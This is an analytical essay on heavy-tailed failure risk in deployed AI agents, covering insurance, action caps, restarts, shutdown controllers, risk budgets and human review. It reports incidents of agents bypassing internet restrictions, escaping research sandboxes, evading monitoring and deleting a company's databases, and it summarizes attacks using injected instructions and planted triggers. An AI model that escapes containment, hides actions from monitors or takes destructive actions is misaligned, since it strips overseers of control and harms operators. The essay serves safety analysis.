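U(c) = c^(1−γ)/(1 − γ),

where γ measures aversion to risk. For γ above 1, utility falls towards minus infinity as c approaches zero. If 1/c has a Pareto tail with index α, expected utility is finite only if α is greater than γ − 1. With γ = 2.5 and α = 2.5 it is finite, and with γ = 3.5 and α = 2 it is infinite. A heavy tail is therefore not enough by itself, and the conclusion depends just as much on how steeply harm grows.

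Nordhaus objects that a utility function with no lower limit would have society spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid even if the chance of its hitting Earth were 1 in 10^1,000,000. Real societies accept tiny chances of disaster when prevention is ruinously expensive. He also points out that the theorem leaves out policy. If nothing could prevent the worst asteroid strikes, they would make the expected loss enormous without affecting any decision. For an agent, this second objection applies only to disasters that supervision couldn't prevent, so the tail still matters to the decision if a supervisor could stop the largest clusters.

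Weitzman (2009) answers an earlier version of these objections in *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique*. He puts less weight on the infinity than on how little anyone knows about extremes. Analysts choose a formula for the damage from small temperature rises and extend it to large ones. If the formula combines the harm from warming with consumption by addition instead of multiplication, the recommended emissions cuts are much stricter, even though both versions can fit the same small losses. He adds that Nordhaus uses the same kind of utility function in his own models, so objecting to its extreme results also casts doubt on those models.

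Nordhaus tests whether the tail controls a decision by repeating the calculation with rarer and rarer events included. For example, a building code that ignores earthquakes rarer than one in 100 years might keep houses 100 metres from a fault line. The planner then recalculates the distance with cut-offs of one in 1,000 years, one in 10,000 and so on. If the distance converges, the planner can ignore the rarest earthquakes, but if it keeps growing, no distance is optimal. In the same test with tolerances of 1%, 0.1% and 0.01%, the absorbable loss must be 40, 46 and 52 failures for the steady system. For the uneven system it must be 56,000, 260,000 and 1.2 million, and it keeps growing unless something limits the size of a cluster.

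The disagreement is therefore mainly about whether the worst loss is finite and whether anyone can put a trustworthy limit on it. If both are true, an expected-value calculation can count ruin in full, and it will often lead to the same caution as a rule against ruin. Nordhaus thinks both are true for climate change, citing ancient climate data and records of past economic disasters. Weitzman doubts that anyone can set a trustworthy limit, and Taleb and colleagues deny that the loss from irreversible global harm is finite. The disagreement also depends on whose loss counts, because an investor can spread the risk of bankruptcy over many companies but nobody can spread the risk of a global catastrophe.

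### Better than people on average

A common argument for deployment is that people make mistakes too, so an agent that does less harm on average should replace them. This argument has merit. If a self-driving car would kill fewer people than human drivers do, more people die while it is delayed, so a developer who insists on perfection may do more harm than good.

In *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?*, Koopman argues that being safer than human drivers on average is necessary but not sufficient. He imagines that self-driving cars replace every human driver in the US and annual road deaths fall from 40,000 to 10,000, but all 10,000 victims are children on marked crossings in school zones, hit by speeding cars that had just run a red light. He expects the public to reject this and thinks they would be right. He proposes a set of minimum requirements instead of a single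 score, including no more average harm than human drivers cause, no substantial shift of risk onto an identifiable group, and no unjustified breaches of traffic law. A car that fails any of them is unacceptable, however well it does on the rest.

Much of his argument is a prediction of what the public will accept, which doesn't show what would be best. If nobody could fix the fault in his example, banning the cars would lead to 30,000 more deaths a year. His requirements are more convincing when the developer can fix the fault, because then the choice is between deploying now and deploying after the repair.

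Koopman also doubts whether many claims about the average are fair. New robotaxis on good roads at low speeds are often compared with a human average that includes drunk drivers and old cars without modern safety features. A software update can make past data a poor guide to the future. Cheaper travel may also increase the miles driven, so total harm can rise while harm per mile falls. If an agent produces half as many faults per task as its predecessor but does ten times as many tasks, it produces five times as many faults. In the uneven system, that would raise the annual chance of a cluster above 10,000 from 12% to 49%.

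### What a staged deployment teaches

Many operators would rather start with a small deployment and expand it if nothing goes wrong. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) endorses a version of this approach, in which developers relax approval requirements as an agent proves reliable and adjust oversight to the risk and reversibility of each action.

Staging limits the damage while the operator learns. From a small deployment, the operator can learn which faults are common, how long detection typically takes and whether staff can actually stop the agent and undo its work, but very little about the largest clusters. Suppose an operator of the uneven system goes through four year-long stages, with 100, 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 faults. The first three have a combined chance of about 1.5% of producing a cluster above 10,000, compared with 12% for the fourth.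 Each later stage has about nine times as many faults as all the earlier stages together.

Suppose the operator gives equal weight to tail indices (α) of 1.2, 1.5 and 2.5, and a pilot with 1,000 faults produces no cluster above 1,000 failures. The probability of this result is 76%, 96% and almost 100% under the three values, respectively. By Bayes' rule, the probability that α is 1.2 falls from 33% to 28%, and the chance of a cluster above 10,000 failures in a full year falls from 32% to 27%. The smaller clusters in the pilot would provide more information about the tail if the whole distribution were sure to follow one of these three curves, but a rare kind of fault can have a different tail from the common ones.

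A short pilot, like a short test run, also cuts off the largest clusters. People supervising the pilot may stop faults that would have continued without them, and the operator needs to know how long those faults would have lasted before removing the supervisors. *READY or Not* (2026) takes a sensible approach to the supervised stage by evaluating the agent and its reviewers together, using a measured or explicitly assumed success rate for the reviews. The result applies only to that combination, not to the agent alone.

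Taleb and colleagues give the Great Moderation, the decades of economic stability before 2008, as an example of misleading calm. It reassured people who relied on historical data while financial firms became more dependent on one another. AI agents also change during a pilot. Trout and colleagues say the length of tasks agents can complete is doubling about every four months. At that pace it grows eightfold in a year, so a year-old record may describe a very different kind of work.

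### A Bayesian formula for the level of oversight

Choosing between full supervision and none may be unnecessary. Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, propose a formula for choosing a level in between. Their automation level A runs from 0 to 1 and is the highest of three scores, for how much the system decides by itself, how hard it is to override, and how slowly people detect its failures. The expected loss per decision is

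P(F) × P(H | F, A) × E[S | H],

where F is a failure, H is harm and S is the severity of the harm. The middle term is the chance that a failure leads to harm at automation level A. The best level minimizes this loss plus the costs of automation and human oversight.

In their credit example, an AI system handles 1,000 loan applications a month, 3% of its decisions fail, and each harmful failure costs $50,000. With high automation, 85% of failures cause harm, which costs $1.275 million a month. With human review, 15% do, which costs $225,000. If the review costs $100,000, the net saving is $950,000.

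To find a level in between, suppose the chance of harm is A² and oversight costs $900,000 × (1 − A) a month. If every failure caused harm, the monthly loss would be $1.5 million, so the total cost is

$900,000 × (1 − A) + $1,500,000 × A².

This is lowest at A = 0.3, where it is $765,000. If severity doubles, the best level falls to 0.15.

The formula assumes that only failures the system carries out cause harm, and that the failure rate doesn't depend on the level of automation. Its main weakness here is that it uses only the average severity. If the loss from each harmful failure instead followed a Pareto distribution with α = 1.5 and the same $50,000 mean, the best level would still be 0.3, but there would be about a 0.6% chance each year of a single loss above $5 million. If α were at most 1, the mean would be infinite, and the formula would rule out every level at which harm was possible.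 The formula also treats severity as independent of automation, whereas slower detection makes clusters larger in the repeated-fault model. Srivastava and Sah acknowledge that failures can compound before anyone notices them, and leave testing the framework to future work.

Their main historical example mistakenly infers the chance of a failure from the size of a single loss. Citing a 2013 Securities and Exchange Commission proceeding, they report that the trading firm Knight Capital lost $440 million in 45 minutes in 2012. They set this loss equal to P(F) × 0.9 × $500 million and conclude that the chance of failure, P(F), was about 98%. But that formula gives the expected loss before any failure, and $440 million is what the firm lost after one occurred. If the chance of failure had been 1 in 1,000, the expected loss would have been $450,000, and the actual loss could still have been $440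 million.

*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) gives an argument for less oversight. People often treat an AI's advice as independent of what they already know, and so count the same information twice. If they do, a sufficiently capable AI makes better decisions alone than a person does with its help. If people combined the information correctly, they would always add something. The paper compares average performance, so it doesn't show whether a person would stop a rare, very large cluster of failures.

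### Insurers face the same decision

An insurer that covers AI agents has to decide how much tail risk it can take on from its customers. Suppose it has 10,000 customers, each with cover of up to $500,000 and a 1% annual chance of a claim for the full amount. The expected cost is $50 million a year. If claims are independent, the cost exceeds about $62 million in only one year in 100. If all the customers use the same AI model and all claim in the same year, once a century on average, the expected cost is still $50 million a year, but the cost in the year they claim is $5 billion.

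A widely repeated remark about this problem is that insurers could handle one $400 million loss but not 10,000 correlated claims. Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (2026) attributes it to an unnamed Aon executive who spoke to the Financial Times. The Decoder's *Major insurers seek to exclude AI related risks from corporate policies* identifies him as Kevin Kalinich and quotes him as referring to "1,000 or 10,000" claims caused by one AI provider's error. Neither article gives the size of each claim. At $500,000 each, 10,000 claims would total $5 billion, and at $400 million each, $4 trillion. According to Trout and colleagues, private insurers together could bear a catastrophe in the low tens of billions, with some strain.

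Kalinich made much the same point to a US Senate subcommittee in *Testimony of Kevin Kalinich* (2025). Insurance depends on risks that are largely independent, and insurers lack loss data for several kinds of AI failure. The Geneva Association, an insurance research body, lists excessive maximum losses among the main obstacles to covering generative AI. Trout and colleagues report that three model providers account for over 80% of deployments, so one defect could affect thousands of policyholders.

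Insurers have responded much as an operator that can absorb only a small loss would. Some refuse the risk, and others limit their exposure. *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, a Wall Street Journal report in the Hindustan Times, says that Verisk, which writes standard policy forms, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in 2026 and is considering others for agents. Munich Re covers errors by AI models up to $50 million, and Infosecurity Magazine gives the example of a $5 million cyber policy that pays at most $500,000 for an AI claim. Some policies exclude a single AI failure that affects many customers at once.

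An operator's insurance may therefore not cover its largest cluster of failures. Even a single failure can fall outside the policy. Infosecurity Magazine points out that cyber policies are often written on the assumption that an intruder caused the loss, but no intruder was involved when a coding agent deleted PocketOS's databases with valid credentials. Operators who count insurance towards the loss they can absorb should check that the policy would pay for their own agent's mistakes.

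Many policies don't mention AI. The Wall Street Journal report credits Aon with estimating that more than 90% of insured AI risk falls under this "silent" cover. PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks* (2026) credits the same figure to the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, though Trout and colleagues themselves cite an outside source for it. PYMNTS also reports that some people in the industry consider the warnings overblown and part of a campaign to sell new policies. This possible sales motive is a fair reason to distrust the size of some estimates, but it doesn't change the arithmetic of correlated claims.

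Trout and colleagues want insurers to use test results to set prices, since records of past losses will always lag behind the technology. Tests can help estimate expected loss, but they provide little evidence about correlated losses, which Trout and colleagues would price separately. They argue for much wider cover but recommend that insurers exclude correlated losses that aren't yet insurable, such as those from the failure of a model provider.

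Several proposals would spread the largest losses across a bigger pool. Trout and colleagues suggest that private insurers cover losses first, followed by a mutual insurer owned by AI developers, bonds whose investors lose money after a catastrophe, and finally the government. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (Allen, 2026) proposes a staged federal backstop along the lines of the Price-Anderson Act, which combines private insurance for US nuclear operators with a fund they all pay into after a major accident.

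A government backstop may be worth preparing in advance because insurers may withdraw suddenly after a disaster. Trout and colleagues note that terrorism cover collapsed after the attacks of 11 September 2001, halting construction projects and grounding airlines until governments stepped in. They think an AI disaster with $100 billion of direct damage could cost the US economy several trillion if insurers, customers and investors all pulled back, though this is a scenario, not a forecast. A backstop could prevent some of that secondary damage. But unless developers paid for the cover according to their risk, it would also weaken their incentive to prevent large clusters, because taxpayers would bear losses that developers could have reduced.

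## Limits that keep a cluster of failures small

An operator who can neither absorb the losses from the largest clusters nor insure against them can still limit how large clusters grow. A cap on the agent's activity sets a maximum cluster size. Other measures make the probability of a cluster fall faster as its size increases, reduce the number of further failures that each failure sets off, or reduce the harm that each failure does.

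### Capping what the agent may do

The operator has to cap something it can count without detecting failures, such as actions, running time, spending or the number of agents, and require fresh authorization before the agent continues past the cap. A cap on failures themselves would miss any that nobody has noticed. If a refund agent may issue 100 refunds per authorization, it can issue at most 100 wrong ones before somebody has a reason to look, however hard the fault is to notice.

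Suppose the cap ends every cluster at K failures. In the uneven system, each n below K adds about 2n × 1.33n^(−1.5), or 2.66n^(−1/2), to the average of the squared count. Adding these up gives, for K above about 100,

E[min(N, K)²] ≈ 5.3√K − 9.

| Cap K | Mean failures per fault | Variance | Clusters cut short, per 100,000 faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 4.9 | 3,500 |
| 100 | 2.7 | 37 | 130 |
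| 1,000 | 2.9 | 151 | 4.2 |
| 10,000 | 2.97 | 514 | 0.13 |
| none | 3 | infinite | 0 |

A loose cap makes the variance finite but leaves it large. With a cap of 10,000, the variance is still about 86 times the steady system's variance of 6, and matching that system would require a cap of 12. Tight caps also take more staff time. If the agent issues a million refunds a year and each renewal takes five minutes, a cap of 1,000 requires about 83 hours of staff time a year and a cap of 100 requires about 833. The loss a company can absorb is a better guide to the right cap than the variance. A company that can recover only 50 payments needs a cap of 50 or less.

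The table assumes that the fault ends when the agent reaches the cap. If somebody renews the authorization without checking for faults, the cluster continues. Suppose instead that the cap is 1,000 and each renewal has a 50% chance of uncovering the fault. A cluster must then survive ten renewals to exceed 10,000 failures, so the expected number of such clusters falls from 0.133 a year to about one in 7,700 years. But if the person renewing can never recognize half of these faults, at least half of the original risk remains, with the same tail index.

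Many agents already have caps, but only on single runs. *PAST-Bench* (2026), a test of personal agents, ended each episode after 300 seconds or a set number of iterations, which was 30 for the agent nanobot and 50 for Hermes. If a scheduled job starts a new run every minute, a limit of 30 iterations per run still allows 43,200 iterations a day.

Delegation weakens a per-agent cap in a similar way. By default, *EffGen* (2026), a framework for agents built on small language models, allows five sub-agents at once and two retries of any that fail. If every agent may take 50 steps per attempt, a parent and one batch of five sub-agents can take 50 + 5 × 3 × 50 = 800 steps. The operator should therefore count the steps of every sub-agent, retry and scheduled run toward a single cap.

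### Restarting long runs

Some programs solve puzzles or scheduling problems by searching with partly random choices, and may finish in seconds on one run but continue almost indefinitely on another run of the same problem. Gomes, Selman and colleagues (2000) found in *Heavy-Tailed Phenomena in Satisfiability and Constraint Satisfaction Problems* that these running times can have heavy tails, and that stopping each run at a fixed cut-off and starting afresh removes the heavy tails. If a run has probability S of exceeding the cut-off, the chance that j runs in a row exceed it is S^j, which shrinks exponentially as j grows.

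Suppose the number of steps an agent spends relying on an early mistake follows the distribution of the uneven system. The chance of more than 10 such steps is 3.5%, and the chance of more than 50 is about 1 in 280. If the operator restarts the agent after every 10 steps and each new run is independent, the chance of more than 50 falls to about 0.035^5, which is less than 1 in 10 million.

Without independence, the benefit can disappear. In the repeated-fault model, q depends on the fault and stays the same across runs. A restarted agent that misreads the same returns policy in the same way is as likely to go unnoticed as before, so the chance of more than 50 failures is still 1 in 280. Real agents probably fall between independence and exact repetition. With a failure rate of 10% and a correlation of 0.5 between runs, which is within the range that Mustahsan and colleagues measured, an agent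 that has just failed has a 55% chance of failing on a second attempt.

Stored state can also keep a restart from being fresh. In *Quine* (2026), an agent can clear its context (the text given to the model) and restart while keeping its progress in files or environment variables. This is useful for long tasks, but a mistaken note in one of those files survives the restart. *EffGen* frees a sub-agent's memory after a run only if other agents don't share it. An operator who wants independent restarts has to clear these stores too, or rebuild them from checked sources.

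Wang and colleagues estimate that restoring the agent's own state to just before the original error would have been enough in 35 of their 95 failed runs. In 56, the fault was in a plan or policy that the restored agent would have followed again.

An agent stopped partway may already have sent payments, so abandoning it can do harm that abandoning a search does not. Wang and colleagues point out that an agent restored from a checkpoint can send the same payments again. Conventional software prevents this by giving each request a key and ignoring duplicates, but a language model rewrites the request, and the second version may not match the first. A time limit also doesn't stop an agent that finishes quickly with a wrong answer.

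### Keeping failures from spreading

If a shared memory transmits half of the failures that each failure triggers, giving each agent its own memory halves the spread factor m. By the branching formula, reducing m from 0.9 to 0.45 cuts the mean cluster size from 10 failures to 1.8 and the variance from 900 to about 2.7.

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* describes an error that spread through shared files. In mid-2025, several agents in a public experiment called the AI Village were organizing an event when OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts. Another agent, Claude Sonnet, couldn't find the list and created an empty file named as if it were an exported contact list. Other agents took the file as proof that the list existed. Four agents spent four days looking for it, although people repeatedly told them it didn't exist. The agents used models from different companies, but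 that wasn't enough to stop the error. Labelling each shared file with its creator and the evidence behind it would have made the empty file easier to question.

Smaller groups also help contain errors. In the infection model from *From Spark to Fire*, with the same illustrative rates as before, ten agents that all read one another's messages have an m of about 1.5. Splitting them into two groups of five that don't communicate lowers m to about 0.67, so most errors die out. But the groups also stop sharing useful information, and a common cause can still make both fail if they use the same model or tools.

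Separate memories achieve less if agents can use one another's permissions. An agent that isn't allowed to issue refunds may ask one that is, and the second agent may treat the request as authorized. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends giving each agent only the permissions its task needs and checking authority again at every privileged action. A single check at the start of a long task isn't enough, because the operator may withdraw a permission partway through, and the agents using it should then stop at once.

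Agents can also delegate without end. *LCM* (2026) describes a safeguard against chains in which each agent hands its whole task to the next and none does any work. Before creating another sub-agent, a sub-agent must state what it is delegating and what it will still do itself, and the software rejects the request if nothing remains. This should stop the simplest chains, but an agent could keep a trivial part of the task and delegate the rest. The rule also doesn't apply when an agent splits its work among parallel sub-agents, so it doesn't limit their number.

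### Stopping everything the agent has started

Stopping an agent may not stop its sub-agents. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, published in August 2026, proposes recursive shutdown, in which stopping a supervising agent also stops the agents it created. In case that fails, it recommends shutting agents down automatically after a time limit, and capping the number of agents running at once, their requests to outside services and their resource use.

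Together, these limits cap the number of actions orphaned agents can take. If at most 20 can run at once, each lasts an hour and each takes up to 1,000 actions an hour, they can take at most 20,000 more actions. This cap holds only if they can't create successors. Otherwise each could start a replacement just before its time ran out, and the group would continue indefinitely without exceeding 20. A sub-agent's expiry time should therefore be no later than its parent's.

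*Safe AI Evaluation* (2026) says that a shutdown must also reach scheduled actions and independently running programs, and warns that stopping an agent can trigger further activity. It proposes a controller that cancels running and pending tasks, disables schedules and withdraws access, using a record of everything the agents have started. Agents must not be able to change the controller or the record. If the record is incomplete, the operator may have to interrupt unrelated work to be sure of stopping everything.

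A stopped run can also look finished. Wang and colleagues scanned 58 failed runs from one collection. In 26 of them, the model provider's content filter ended the run, and the surrounding software then delivered a final answer that no agent had produced. If a payment system accepted such an answer, the safe stop would lead to a new failure.

### Making each failure less harmful

A cap on the number of actions doesn't help if one permitted action can do irreversible harm. Even a cap of one action would have allowed the PocketOS deletion. More generally, capping the number of failures does little to prevent extreme losses when a single failure can be extremely severe. Suppose the severity of each failure has a tail index of 1.2 and is independent of the number of failures. The chance of an extreme total is then roughly the mean number of failures times the chance that one failure is that severe.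 Capping the uneven system at 10 failures per fault lowers the mean from 3 to 2.2, which makes an extreme total only about 27% less likely.

The operator has to limit what a single action can do. A refund agent can have a limit on the size of each refund as well as on the number of refunds, and a file-management agent can have permission to move files to a recoverable folder but not to erase them.

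A delay before actions take effect gives the operator time to cancel them, which is very good at removing ordinary clusters but almost useless against the largest. Suppose the company holds every refund long enough that the last 100 wrong ones are still pending when somebody notices the fault. In the uneven system, the average number of wrong refunds that go out falls from 3 per fault to 0.27. But clusters that put more than 10,000 wrong refunds into customers' accounts become only 1.5% rarer, and the variance is still infinite. Delays also help only if people can notice a mistake while the refund is pending. If the first sign of trouble is a customer's bank statement, the delay postpones detection by the same amount and prevents no wrong refunds.

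Backups limit the loss from a deletion to the work done since the last backup, provided the agent's credentials can't delete the backups. Slow corruption is harder to undo because each new backup contains it. If a fault corrupts 100 records a day and the company keeps backups for 30 days, no clean backup remains after 3,000 failures. With 100,000 faults a year, the uneven system produces about 0.8 clusters a year of more than 3,000 failures.

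Reversing an action that affects another organization usually depends on that organization's cooperation. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* notes that disputes and legal remedies work at human speed, and suggests agreeing beforehand on cancellation periods for valuable transactions. It recommends human approval for irreversible actions and automated rules for low-risk, reversible ones. The agent shouldn't decide which actions need approval. It is safer to require approval by default for any type of action that the operator hasn't already classified as reversible, since a deletion command may look like routine maintenance.

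### A risk budget across an agent's steps

A series of actions can be dangerous even if each one would pass a separate check. *Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety* (Pan, Tian and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving the whole series a single risk budget. Before each action, the method samples several possible outcomes, gives each a risk score, and averages the highest few scores, with the most weight on the worst. If this average is less than the remaining budget, the action goes ahead and the risk score of its actual outcome is subtracted from the budget. Otherwise, the agent has to try a different action. After several rejections, for example three, the method ends the task with a safe standard reply.

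Suppose 8 units of the budget remain and the method samples 20 outcomes, of which 19 use 1 unit and one uses 30. The plain average is 2.45, so a rule based on averages would allow the action. With the cut-off the paper recommends, only the two outcomes that use the most units count. Their average is 15.5, so the method rejects the action.

Pan and colleagues tested the method mainly against deliberate attacks. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded in one benchmark, averaged across four language models.

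| Type of attack | No defence | Best other defence | Risk budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious instructions in the user's request | 77% | 64% | 45% |
| Malicious instructions in material the agent reads | 49% | 46% | 30% |
| Hidden trigger planted in advance | 85% | 64% | 35% |

The first and second rows imply reductions of 41% and 39% compared with no defence. The paper's text gives average reductions of 48% and 70%, which don't follow from its results for these four models. On another benchmark, AgentDojo, the method cut the success rate of attacks on GPT-5.2 from 6.8% to 1.4% and barely changed the share of tasks completed.

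Replacing the average of the worst outcomes with a plain average raised the success rate of the first type of attack on GPT-5.2 from 48% to 78%, and removing the shared budget raised it from 48% to 81%. These results support both parts of the design. But both reduced versions also did worse than having no defence, which gave a 70% success rate, so something other than the missing part may have contributed.

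The method depends on its risk scorer, which combines fixed rules about tools, secrets and outside destinations with a language model's judgement. Pan and colleagues report that the method still works when 10% of the scores are wrong. This suggests that it can tolerate scattered errors, but not that it would work if the scorer consistently treated one kind of harmful action as safe. They also measured the tail with risk scores, so their evidence that the method thins the tail does not cover harm that the scorer overlooks.

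The "tail" here is also likely to miss very rare outcomes, since a sample of 20 has only a 2% chance of including one that occurs once in 1,000 times. And because the budget covers a single task, a system might issue refunds that are 2% too large in every task for a year without exceeding it, as each error costs almost nothing. The method is better suited to stopping a risky sequence of actions than to catching a small fault that repeats across tasks.

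### When to stop the agent

A sudden rise in the variance-to-mean ratio of daily failure counts can indicate that failures share a cause or are spreading. Suppose an agent averages two independent failures a day and the operator calculates the ratio for each ten-day period. An alarm set at a ratio of 1.7 would go off by chance in about one period in twenty, or 1.8 times a year. An alarm set at 2.8 would go off by chance roughly once every few decades, but it would also miss smaller clusters. If the other nine days were ordinary, it would take a day with about 11 failures to set it off, compared with 8 for the lower setting.

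If each stop costs $20,000, the lower trigger's false alarms cost $36,000 a year. That is worth paying if a real cluster occurs once every five years and stopping it saves $1 million. But about nine alarms in ten would be false, and staff who learn this may stop taking them seriously. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* suggests a graduated response to overuse of shared resources, from slowing agents down to pausing the whole system. Similarly, the lower trigger here could slow the agent and the higher one could stop it, which would make false alarms cheaper.

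The variance of real failure counts often exceeds their mean for harmless reasons, such as a busy Monday, so the operator should set the trigger relative to the agent's usual variance-to-mean ratio, not to 1. The operator also needs a limit on the total number of failures, because the ratio can stay at 1 while failures rise steadily from two a day to 20. Neither limit catches a fault if nobody notices its failures.

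One severe event should be enough to stop an agent, without any statistical test. When failures are heavy-tailed, most of the harm in a bad year comes from one cluster, so an operator who waits for a second severe event may already have suffered the most serious loss. The trigger has to be well below the loss the operator can absorb, because stopping takes time. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, a training run at OpenAI failed to stop automatically in September 2026, causing confusion over whether it should have stopped. Staff ended it manually about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert. An agent that takes 1,000 actions an hour would take 2,500 in that time.

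### How the 2026 pauses ended

OpenAI's first pause, which followed the attack on Hugging Face, stopped reinforcement learning, or training by reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August, also cited early evidence that the company's next model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability under its safety rules. Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that the company used the time to strengthen its research environments, try to break into them, and expand monitoring.

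OpenAI restarted smaller training runs and evaluations first, and held back the largest planned run while it waited for more evidence about the model's behaviour and the safeguards. That run restarted on 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*.

Anthropic halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its higher-risk reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks, as it explained on 31 August in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. This was the work most closely related to its own incidents.

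On 20 September, 23 days after OpenAI restarted its largest run, an agent in another training run got around the company's restrictions on internet access. OpenAI's case for the run's safety had assumed that the model couldn't reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The company stopped the run and then paused all training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. Business Standard reports that resuming required both confirmation that the gap was closed and further attempts to break the system's defences. OpenAI also decided not to resume training the model involved.

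The second pause lasted 11 days and ended on 1 October. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* describes how OpenAI had teams of agents try to escape from its research environments. The agents found previously unknown software flaws and badly configured services that let them escape, move between systems and reach the internet. OpenAI fixed these problems and improved its monitoring and shutdown systems. It said it had found no easy way for agents to reach the internet undetected by its monitors.

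Stating the conditions before the tests was good practice, because it made it harder to declare success just to end an expensive pause. The tests are mixed evidence because they removed several escape routes but kept finding new ones, which suggests that others remain. OpenAI also judged for itself whether it had met the conditions. On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, reported weaknesses from a pilot review earlier in the year, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) says that OpenAI told the two organizations it had patched all the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but that they had not verified the fixes.

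An operator preparing to restart should recreate the conditions that led to the failure. If a fault appears once in 10,000 ordinary runs, 1,000 clean runs after a repair are weak evidence that it worked, because an unrepaired agent would have a 90% chance of passing them all. A better test would resemble Anthropic's simulations of a faulty test environment, in which Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions about 80% of the time. An agent that had not improved would have about a 1 in 10 million chance of completing ten independent runs of that kind without taking any such action.

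The same tests should include the stop mechanism, since OpenAI's automatic stop failed in September. After that, the operator can restart with a much lower cap. If the cap drops from 10,000 payments per authorization to 100, a failed repair can cause at most 100 wrong payments before the next check.

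## Arranging human review and independent checks

A cap limits the size of a cluster even if nobody recognizes a failure. Review can end the cluster much sooner if the reviewers recognize faults everybody else has missed and still have time to look when many failures arrive at once.

### What a second check adds

Suppose an auditor examines a random 1% of the refund agent's payments, recognizes every wrong one, and stops the fault as soon as she finds it. Each failure then has an extra 1% chance of ending the cluster, however hard the fault is for other people to notice, so

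P(N > n with the audit) = P(N > n) × 0.99^n.

In the uneven system, the audit reduces the chance that one fault causes more than 1,000 failures from about 4 in 100,000 to about 2 in a billion. The average number of failures per fault falls only from 3 to 2.6, so a manager who judged the audit by the average would think it achieved very little.

The audit does so well because it has the same 1% chance of catching each failure, even when the fault is one that nobody else notices. Suppose the second check is instead another employee who reads the same customer complaints as the first and notices each failure with the same probability q. Both employees will miss a fault that almost never draws a complaint, even though their average q of 0.6 is sixty times the auditor's 1%.

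| Second check | Mean failures per fault | Clusters above 1,000, with 100,000 faults a year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 4.2 a year |
| Another employee reading the same complaints | 1.9 | 1.5 a year |
| Random 1% audit | 2.6 | one in about 5,500 years |
| Random 1% audit that can't recognize half of the faults | 2.8 | 2.1 a year |

Wang and colleagues give the general rule that the chance of two checks both missing an error is the chance that the first misses it, multiplied by the chance that the second misses an error the first has missed. The operator can't work out the second probability from the second check's overall accuracy, and so has to measure it on errors that got past the first check.

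The last row of the table shows the most worrying case. If the auditor misreads the returns policy in the same way as the agent, she will approve the same kind of wrong refund every time, and checking more refunds won't help. Random slips matter much less. Even if she overlooks one wrong refund in five at random, clusters above 1,000 still occur only about once in 730 years.

The share of payments she needs to check depends on the absorbable loss, B. To make clusters larger than B a hundred times rarer, she has to audit about 4.6/B of all payments, which is 0.05% if B is 10,000 but about 9% if B is 50. Random audits can therefore guard against enormous clusters with relatively few checks, but a company that can recover only a few dozen payments needs many more. The calculation also assumes that she checks each selected payment immediately. If she checks a day later, a day's failures can occur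 before the check.

### Staffing for the average

Suppose reviewers can handle 50 suspect cases a day and receive 10 on average. If cases arrived independently, a day with more than 50 would practically never happen, and the team would look too large. Now suppose a single fault produces 1,000 cases at once. Because ordinary cases keep arriving, the team reduces the backlog by only 40 a day and needs 25 days to clear it. If reviewers take cases in order of arrival, an unrelated emergency that comes in the next morning waits about 20 days.

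Keeping spare reviewers is expensive. Doubling the team cuts the recovery to 11 days, but clearing the backlog in one day would take a team about 100 times as large as the average workload requires. Staff who normally do other work could help in a crisis, but they would need regular practice at reviewing.

A cheaper option is triage, in which reviewers take severe new cases first so that these don't wait behind the backlog, which still takes 25 days to clear. Grouping cases with the same cause saves more time. A thousand refunds based on one misread clause need only one diagnosis, and perhaps one script to reverse them. But a group may include cases with a different cause. If 50 of the 1,000 do, a reviewer who checks 20 at random has about a 35% chance of seeing none of them.

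The operator can also make the agent slow down automatically as the queue grows. If the agent needs approval before each action and starts nothing new while 100 cases are waiting, the backlog never exceeds two days' work. Slowing the agent does much less for failures that have already happened. Pausing it completely once the 1,000 cases are discovered shortens the recovery only from 25 days to 20, though it also stops the fault from adding more cases.

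Many operators could tolerate some delay. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) surveyed people who build agents and interviewed 20 teams. Among respondents whose agents were already in use, 66% allowed response times of minutes or longer, and some of the interviewed teams processed requests in hourly or overnight batches. A two-day queue would still be too long for many operators.

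None of these arrangements helps with a fault that nobody has noticed, because its failures never enter the queue.

### When many robotaxis need help at once

Waiting for a reviewer can itself do harm. A robotaxi that stops in traffic until a remote assistant answers may block a junction or an ambulance.

Suppose a company has 1,000 vehicles, each of which requests help from a human assistant once every ten hours on average, and each request takes two minutes. On average, about three assistants are busy at a time. If requests are independent and ten assistants are on duty, more than ten vehicles need help at once less than 0.1% of the time.

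A power cut then turns off the traffic lights across the city, and 300 vehicles ask for help within a few minutes. Ten assistants can answer 300 requests an hour, but ordinary requests take up 100 of those, so the backlog takes an hour and a half to clear. If each stopped vehicle blocks others and sets off an average of 0.5 further requests, the total doubles to 600 and the delay to three hours. Ten assistants were ample when requests were independent, but the power cut causes many requests at once and the blocked roads cause more.

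The queue is far less dangerous if vehicles can pull out of traffic without help. An assistant can also clear the backlog almost immediately by giving all 300 vehicles one instruction, such as to treat every dark signal as a stop sign. But a bad instruction would then affect all 300 vehicles, making the assistant another common cause of failure, so a second person should check the instruction before it goes out.

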